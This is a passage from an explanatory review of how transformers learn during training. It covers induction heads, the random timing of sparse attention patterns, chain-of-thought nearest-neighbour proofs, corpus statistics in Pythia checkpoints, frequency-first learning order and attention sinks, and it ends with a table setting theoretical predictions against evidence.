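If the vectors $u_i$ have length one and are nearly orthogonal, multiplying $W$ by $u_j$ gives approximately $v_j$, the partner of $u_j$. With 100 random pairs in 1,024 dimensions, the correct partner scores about 1 and the others typically score within about 0.05 of zero. Gradient descent creates such memories because each step adds a weighted sum of such pairs to the output weights.

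An induction head needs three memories:

- The first layer's attention pairs each position with the one before it.
- The second layer's attention pairs each query token with the mark for "comes after this token".
- The output weights pair each attended token with the same token as a prediction.

Global bigrams need only one memory, which maps the current token to the next and receives a useful gradient from the first step. The zero-gradient argument suggests that the induction head takes longer to learn. Changing the second layer's attention does little to reduce the loss until the output weights can copy, and the marks from the first layer don't help prediction until the second layer responds to them. This dependence between the parts would also explain why the circuit tends to appear suddenly.

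Olsson, Elhage and colleagues had already observed this sudden appearance in language models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They studied 34 transformers during training and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this difference developed in a short period early in training, while induction heads were forming. The loss curve had a visible bump during that period.

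The researchers also changed the architecture so that each key vector included part of the previous token's key. This supplies the first step directly, so even one-layer models can form induction heads. The improvement in predictions for later tokens shifted to match when the heads formed. In small models without MLPs, disabling induction heads gave strong causal evidence of their role. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

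Gonon and colleagues saw the same pattern on their match-and-copy task, which contains no text. In ordinary transformers with 2 to 32 layers, previous-token heads and induction heads appeared together, just as the loss dropped. The previous-token heads were always in an earlier layer than the induction heads. When the researchers retrained only the input and output embeddings of one trained model, it quickly adapted to a standard benchmark of handwritten characters, so its heads had learned more than the statistics of the original data.

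Single-layer solutions may help before an induction head forms. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the first layer's direct effect on the output reduced the loss early in training, perhaps through skip-trigrams. By the end of training, removing this effect lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

### When a pattern appears is partly chance

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, published in June 2026, examined Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts per size. In one task, the model saw a string, then the same string without its last token, and had to predict that token. All ten models succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied widely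 among models of the same size.

The researchers then took the last saved model that failed and gave some of its heads the attention patterns of the next saved model, which succeeded. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads, including a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern, recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that attention was the missing part. It is less clear how sudden the change was, because the saved models are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. For other prompts of the same kind, the selected heads overlapped nearly five times as much as random choices would, but in one model the overlap was hardly more than chance.

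The study used two artificial tasks to find out what makes a pattern hard to learn. The first is the one-layer task mentioned earlier, in which each output bit is the sum, modulo 2, of some of the input bits. With 8 input bits, the model learned the task however many bits each sum used. With 16, sums of about half the bits were the hardest. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except sums of a single bit or of all the bits. Sums of all the bits are probably easy because attending equally to every bit is already the right pattern. The model learned the output bits in different orders and at different times depending on its random starting point.

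The second task is a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The model has to work out from earlier rows which of 256 rules applies, and one layer wasn't enough for this. With four layers, the model went longer without progress as the rows got longer, and with 512 cells it learned nothing in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers raised the attention logits of the relevant cells, the period without progress lasted only about 100 steps for any row length.

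More heads helped on both tasks. The researchers suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately, so adding heads raises the chance that one will find it. This fits Snell and colleagues' earlier result with eight heads. With the total width fixed at 128, the model learned the bit task even with 128 heads of one dimension each. It learned the automaton task more slowly with heads that small, probably because they could not carry enough information about the rule.

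More layers don't always help. On the bit task, models with 8 or 12 layers failed where a one-layer model succeeded. Both artificial tasks use fixed positions, but an induction head has to find a different position in each text, so length and sparsity may affect it differently.

### Written steps in place of layers

A model can also use the same layer several times, adding each intermediate result to its input. Researchers call this chain of thought. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction* (Wu and Cao, 2026) proves that chain of thought lets a single layer learn a task that it can't do in one pass.

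The input is a set of points labelled +1 or −1 and an unlabelled query point. The model must predict the majority label among the $K$ points nearest to the query. For $K=1$, sharp attention on the nearest point is enough. For odd $K$ from 3 up to two less than the number of points, every one-layer, one-head model without an MLP gets some inputs wrong.

The reason is easiest to see for $K=3$ with five points, if a point's influence on the result depends only on its distance. Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the influences at three increasing distances.

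- If these are the three nearest points, the second and third must be able to outvote the first, so $w_2 + w_3 > w_1$.
- If two other points are closer and have opposite labels, the first point decides the vote, and the other two should not count at all. It must outweigh them whatever their labels, so $w_1 > w_2 + w_3$.

With written steps, the model picks one neighbour at a time. After each pass, it writes a vector that contains the query, marks for the points already chosen, and the running sum of labels. All points lie on a sphere, so their similarity to the query is between −1 and 1. Subtracting 2 from the score of every marked point therefore puts it below all the unmarked points. The table shows the scores for five points, with the highest in bold.

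| Pass | Point 1 (+) | Point 2 (−) | Point 3 (−) | Point 4 (+) | Point 5 (+) | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.9** | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.1 | **0.7** | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.1 | −1.3 | **0.4** | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1 |

The final sum is negative, so the prediction is −1.

Wu and Cao proved that gradient descent finds this procedure when all attention weights start at zero. The strength of the similarity score and the penalty for marked points both grow without limit, and their ratio approaches 2. The model is trained only on the correct first step, but the same weights also work for later steps. The proof uses exact averages and a fixed value matrix. In experiments with ordinary gradient descent on 20 points, accuracy approached 100% for $K = 1$, 3 and 5, while models trained to answer directly for $K = 3$ or 5 were much less accurate.

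These steps are vectors in a designed format, not words, and the training target includes the marks, so the model doesn't have to develop a notation during training.

A model could, in principle, solve an induction task the same way. In the first pass, the last "Mrs" attends to the earlier one and stores its position. In the second, the model attends to the next position and copies "Dalby". Sanford and colleagues' bound does not apply here, because Alice's sums for the second pass depend on the result of the first. Bob would have to send her that result, and if he can send messages, he can tell her which bit he wants.

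## Tests of the predictions on large language models

Testing a theory of training on a language model requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Few developers publish them, so several of the tests use Pythia, a family of open models from 2023. Its developers released 154 checkpoints per model: the starting weights, every power of two up to step 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* used these checkpoints to trace when attention patterns abruptly appear. The early checkpoints matter most for testing the theory because most of the proofs concern the beginning of training.

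### Corpus statistics in Pythia

The theorem of Im and colleagues derives the early weights from tables of corpus statistics, but for a model without MLPs in which every token has its own dimension. In Pythia-1.4B, about 50,000 tokens share 2,048 dimensions, and each layer has an MLP and several heads, so one can't compare its weight matrices with the formulas directly. Im and colleagues instead worked out how each layer relates tokens to one another:

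1. They gave the model one token at a time, without any context, and recorded the vector entering each layer and the vector leaving it. Over the whole vocabulary, this gives two tables per layer, with one row per token.
2. For attention, they averaged the product of the query and key matrices over a layer's heads and multiplied the average on both sides by the table of incoming vectors. The result has one entry per pair of tokens, like $Z$.
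3. They computed the covariance matrix of this result, which records how similarly the layer treats any two tokens. They compared it with the covariance matrix of $Q$, the attention table in the theorem, by cosine similarity.
4. For the value weights and the MLP, they compared the covariance matrix of the outgoing vectors with that of $C^\top B^\top$, the value table in the theorem.

Early in training, the match was very strong in all layers for the outgoing vectors and in all but the first for attention. It then declined gradually, starting with the earlier layers, though much of it lasted relatively long.

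The corpus statistics came from 100,000 OpenWebText samples, but Pythia was trained on the Pile. Statistics from a third corpus, FineWeb, gave very similar results. The match therefore seems to reflect general patterns of English web text rather than details of the training set.

A further test suggests why the first layer is an exception. When Im and colleagues left out the MLP's contribution to the outgoing vectors, the similarity changed little except in the first layer, where the MLP seems to create the predicted relations between tokens. In Pythia, a layer's attention and MLP receive the same input, so the first layer's attention receives only the raw embeddings, before any MLP has processed them. In the theorem, attention can learn a separate logit for every pair of tokens from the start, regardless of the embeddings. The theorem's fixed, separate token vectors are therefore the most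 likely cause of the mismatch.

The theorem also gives every layer the same formula at the same time, but the individual heads developed at different rates. Among the heads that Im and colleagues examined in layers 2, 13 and 24, those in layer 2 were the last to resemble the formula, and those in layer 13 were the first to diverge from each other. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) compared heads by attention entropy in several open models and also found that shallow layers develop slowly, but the heads that differentiated first were in the deepest layers rather than the middle ones. Both results could be right, because Im and colleagues measured which tokens a head relates, while attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention.

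### What the similarity score can establish

A covariance matrix discards some information about the outgoing vectors, which is an advantage. If training rotated all of a layer's vectors together, neither the relations between tokens nor the covariance matrix would change.

The same property weakens the test for attention, because reversing the sign of every attention logit leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. A layer that avoided exactly the tokens it was predicted to attend to would therefore score the same as one that followed the theorem. The comparison shows that Pythia's early attention groups tokens in the predicted way, but not that it favours the predicted tokens.

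A high score can also come from a single strong pattern. For example, two covariance matrices might each have one main direction in which tokens vary, ten times as strong as each of 20 others. If the matrices share only the main direction and the others are unrelated, their cosine similarity is still $100/120 = 0.83$. A general contrast between frequent and rare tokens might produce such a direction. The theorem claims much more than this contrast, so a table built from word frequencies alone would be a useful control.

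As on TinyStories, the score also does not test the predicted growth rates. The TinyStories experiment is much stronger evidence because it compared the weights themselves with the formulas, though for a much simpler model. The Pythia experiment adds the finding that the token relations in the formulas persist in models with MLPs, many heads and ordinary embeddings.

### Narrowing and widening in OPT and Pythia

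*JoMA* predicts that attention first narrows to a few prominent tokens and then widens as the MLP weights of less prominent tokens catch up. Tian and colleagues looked for this in checkpoints of OPT-2.7B and of Pythia with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using WikiText-103 as the input. Attention entropy showed the fall and rise only weakly. The pattern was clearer in the weights leading into the MLP's hidden nodes, which they measured by stable rank:

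$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. The stable rank is 1 if only one direction contributes and 3 if three contribute equally and the rest not at all. The stable rank depends only on the weights, not on the choice of test text, which Tian and colleagues consider an advantage over attention entropy.

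If the two weights in the earlier example, with targets of 3 and 2.5, belong to different hidden nodes, the predicted stable rank starts at 1.69, falls to 1.32 when the first weight has nearly reached its target, and returns to 1.69 once the second has caught up.

In the top layers of the real models, the stable rank fell and rose in this way, but in the bottom layers it only fell. Tian and colleagues attribute this to learning in the layers above, which *JoMA* describes only qualitatively.

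The fall in stable rank is weak evidence for the theory on its own. A random matrix of the size used in Pythia-1.4B's MLPs has a stable rank of about 900, and almost anything the model learns will make a few directions stand out and lower that number. The later rise is more specific evidence, but changes in the learning rate or the gradual effect of weight decay could also cause it by evening out the directions.

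Pythia is also a problematic test case because its attention and MLP run side by side, whereas the conserved relation in *JoMA* requires hidden nodes that take the output of attention as input. The relation therefore has no direct counterpart within a Pythia layer. A rise in stable rank there could still come from small weights catching up, but we could not infer from it that attention had followed.

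Average entropy is also a crude measure of attention. Many heads in language models develop attention sinks, putting most of their weight on the first token. Attention spread evenly over 64 tokens has an entropy of 4.16. If a head moves 90% of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy drops to 0.74, although its preferences among the other tokens have not changed. Sinks could therefore hide a modest widening of attention over the other tokens as they form. Measuring entropy only over those tokens would help to separate the two effects.

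*Scan and Snap* predicts that attention nearly stops changing during training. *$S^3$* (2026), a paper on combining the weights of reasoning models, reports that attention entropy nearly stops changing as models train. This agrees with the prediction, but average entropy can stay constant while individual heads continue to change in opposite directions. The result also doesn't show whether attention stopped because the output weights had removed most of the error, which is the cause in the theory.

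### Frequencies first, then longer patterns

The order in which models learn simple word statistics is much better documented. An n-gram model predicts each word from the $n-1$ words before it, using counts from a corpus, so a unigram model uses only overall word frequencies.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five copies of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from different random starts, saving 222 checkpoints of each. They computed the probability that each checkpoint gave to a million tokens of unseen text and correlated the results with those of n-gram models. The correlation peaked first for the unigram model, at around step 1,000, and then for the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in that order.

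The generated text changed accordingly. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the output consisted of "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". The sampling method exaggerates this repetitiveness, because at the setting the researchers used, a token with twice the probability of another appears about ten times as often. But the correlations show that the underlying preference for frequent tokens is real.

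Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same order in 1,418 checkpoints, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They also tried to explain the models' word probabilities using each word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. When the influence of frequency peaked, together these accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The share later fell, most in the largest models, but never below half. The influence of frequency declined as that of the 5-grams grew, and both then levelled off.

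Similarity in meaning had an influence from early in training, even after the researchers accounted for the other two quantities. This is to be expected, since the context table $C$ links words such as "pond" and "fish".

Correlations with n-grams need some care, because the statistics overlap. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) separates them with the identity

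$$\ln p(\text{word} \mid \text{previous word}) = \ln p(\text{word}) + \mathrm{PMI},$$

where PMI, the pointwise mutual information, is what the previous word adds. If "ball" makes up 0.1% of a text but 2% of the words after "red", the three terms are −3.9, −6.9 and 3.0. A model that knew only word frequencies would get the −6.9 right and would already correlate with bigram probabilities. The successive peaks are better evidence than any single correlation, and the regressions of Michaelov and colleagues partly solve the problem by including frequency alongside the 5-grams.

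Newer models seem to follow the same course. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* includes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. For each token in a test text, the researchers measured how much context was needed to predict it 90% as well as with the full context. The more context a token needed, the later the model learned it on average, and this trend continued beyond 256 tokens of context. Tokens that need a long context may also be rarer or come from harder material such as code, so context length may not be the only cause of the delay.

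### What the order says about the theory

The first stage distinguishes between two of the theories. The model of Im and colleagues learns word pairs from its first step, because every token has its own row of output scores. The model in *Focus and Dilution* first learns overall frequencies, as language models do, probably because every position in a text provides evidence about them and a model with shared dimensions can use all of that evidence at once.

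Random starting weights also matter little at this stage, as both theories suggest. In the runs of Chang and colleagues, the five models' predictions were most similar when they matched the unigram model. They then diverged slightly until the models approached the 5-gram stage, and converged again later in training.

The order of the stages is much weaker evidence about attention. Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a recurrent network) on the same sequences in the same order. All three went through the same stages. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between the word probabilities of any two of these models was at least 0.93. These results are compatible with a theory in which attention learns late, but also with any theory in which simple statistics produce stronger gradients than complicated ones.

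Most one-layer theories leave out token positions, so they don't cover the later stages. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) suggests one reason these stages occur. The paper shows that when a model has to infer n-grams from its prompt, the gradient nearly vanishes at solutions that use only a shorter context. Training can therefore linger at each of these solutions before the model learns to use more context. The statistics in the checkpoint studies come from the training corpus rather than the prompt, so the result is an analogy and not a direct explanation.

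### Attention to an uninformative first token

*Scan and Snap* predicts that attention moves to tokens that help identify the next token. Attention sinks seem to be the opposite, because they are defined as tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. Other sinks are punctuation marks and words with little meaning.

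In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as a sink if the first of 64 tokens received more than 30% of the head's attention on average. They then replaced the text with random tokens, or with a single token repeated 64 times.

| Model | Sink heads, ordinary text | Sink heads, random tokens | Sink heads, repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
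| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Co-occurrence can't explain attention sinks that form on random tokens. These sinks depend on a token being first in the sequence. Mistral and LLaMA encode only the distances between tokens, so when all tokens are identical, their internal vectors are identical too, and the first token can't be distinguished from the rest. GPT-2 adds a separate vector for each position, so its first token is still distinct.

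Gu and colleagues also trained LLaMA-style models with about 60 million parameters. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became stronger. They were weaker with a low learning rate and disappeared when there was too little training data. Raising weight decay from zero to 0.5 increased the share of heads that were sinks from 15% to 41%. At 5.0, almost no heads were sinks, but the model also predicted much worse.

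### Function or optimisation bias

A common explanation is that sinks let a head do nothing, even though its softmax weights must sum to one. An induction head, for example, has no earlier copy to find when the current token is new. It can then attend to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the output. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are indeed much smaller than those of other tokens.

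Under the basic update rule for attention logits, a token can gain attention without being informative if the alternatives are worse. Suppose a head attends evenly to three tokens, one neutral with a helpfulness of 0 and two misleading with a helpfulness of −0.5 each. The average is −0.33, so the neutral token's logit rises at a rate of 0.11 and the other two fall at a rate of 0.06 each.

The data and architecture in *Scan and Snap* rule this out. A single head serves all predictions, and the theory concentrates on contexts that contain distinct tokens, so the head always has something useful to attend to. The model also doesn't encode positions, so no token can take on this role by being first.

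Varre and colleagues propose a different cause for attention sinks. In their polarisation theorem, attention becomes one-hot without the task requiring it. They argue that if a head only needed a constant output, it could get one just as well by spreading attention over several tokens. Sinks might therefore result from how gradient descent acts on the softmax, whether or not they are useful.

The test on language models compared two published 7-billion-parameter models with matching hyperparameters and training compute, one using softmax attention and the other sigmoid attention. On text from the Pile, the softmax model placed a much larger share of its attention on the top token. Gu and colleagues had already found that models with up to a billion parameters form no sinks with unnormalised sigmoid attention.

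These comparisons show that softmax normalisation plays a part, but they can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict the same result. Sigmoid attention removes the competition between tokens that drives polarisation. It also lets a head give every token a weight near zero, so the head no longer needs a sink to do nothing.

The details of the sinks fit the functional explanation better. The polarisation theorem requires the winning token to have the largest value throughout training, but in language models the winning token is usually the first one, whose value vectors are unusually small. Varre and colleagues also cite work in which heads attended to the sink on some kinds of text but not on others, as expected if the sink serves as an off switch for the head.

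Optimisation bias could still explain why attention collects on one token when several neutral ones would do. But the first token is also an obvious choice because it is the only token in the context that all other positions can attend to, and its internal vectors do not depend on the rest of the text. Both explanations can be true, and sinks may have other functions too. For example, Varre and colleagues mention a proposal that sinks prevent the tokens' representations from becoming too similar.

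Post-training can remove most of a model's attention sinks. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 with sparse attention. In the original model, attention to the starting token rose after the early layers and stayed high. In the sparse version, it was concentrated in the first three layers and close to zero from layer 5 on.

In the one-layer theory, narrow attention means that the model has found the most useful tokens, but in Qwen3-0.6B it more often meant that a head was contributing little. *Sparse Growing Transformer* found that heads with consistently low entropy, meaning narrow attention, mostly behaved as sinks or attended to nearby tokens. Heads with high entropy spread their attention selectively over informative tokens across the text, and disabling them harmed performance the most.

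Attention sinks may have affected the Pythia comparison. Im and colleagues gave the model each token on its own, so every token was in first position. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's internal vectors become far larger than those of other tokens from the second layer on. If Pythia develops the same feature, the vectors measured at its later checkpoints would be those of tokens acting as sinks rather than tokens in a sentence. Some of the drift away from the formulas could then come from the method. Placing another token in front of each one would be a simple way to check this.

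Heads may still prefer distinct tokens when the sink is excluded. A direct test would compare, for each query token, the attention logits of the remaining tokens with their signal strength from *JoMA*. The covariance comparison can't replace that test because it doesn't show which tokens attention favours.

### Predictions and evidence

The last column of the table gives the simplification that most plausibly explains each mismatch or makes a prediction hard to test. These are judgements, since nobody has removed the simplifications one at a time in a large model.

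| Prediction | Simplified model | Small models on real text | Large language models | Most plausible cause of the mismatch or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights learn before attention | Proved for several tasks | Seen on TinyStories | No direct test | Plain gradient descent; Adam could shorten the lag |
| Early weights follow corpus statistics | Proved for the first updates of the output and value weights | Seen on TinyStories | Similar token relations in Pythia-1.4B, except in the first layer's attention | Separate, fixed token vectors |
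| Overall frequencies come before word pairs | Derived for small starting weights and a few tokens | Seen in GPT-2 | Seen up to 12 billion parameters, and also in models without softmax attention | Fixed token vectors, in theories that start with pairs |
| Attention favours distinct, frequent tokens | Proved for slightly overlapping classes | Partly seen in sentiment classifiers | Contradicted by sinks; untested for the other tokens | Data that always contain a useful token; no positions |
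| Very frequent tokens gain attention, then lose some | Partly proved | Seen for a handful of tokens | Untested | Very small starting weights |
| Attention nearly stops changing | Derived with approximations | Seen on WikiText | Entropy nearly constant; cause untested | Plain gradient descent at a constant rate |
| Faster output learning leaves attention more spread out | Derived with approximations | Untested | Untested | Separate learning rates, which real training rarely uses |
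| Attention narrows, then widens | Derived with approximations | Seen in one-layer models on WikiText | Weak in attention, clearer in the top layers' MLP weights | A single layer whose MLP reads its attention; no sinks |
| Attention ends up on one token | Proved in several models, with exceptions | Untested | Untested as a limit; sink heads come close | Unlimited training; targets that don't conflict |
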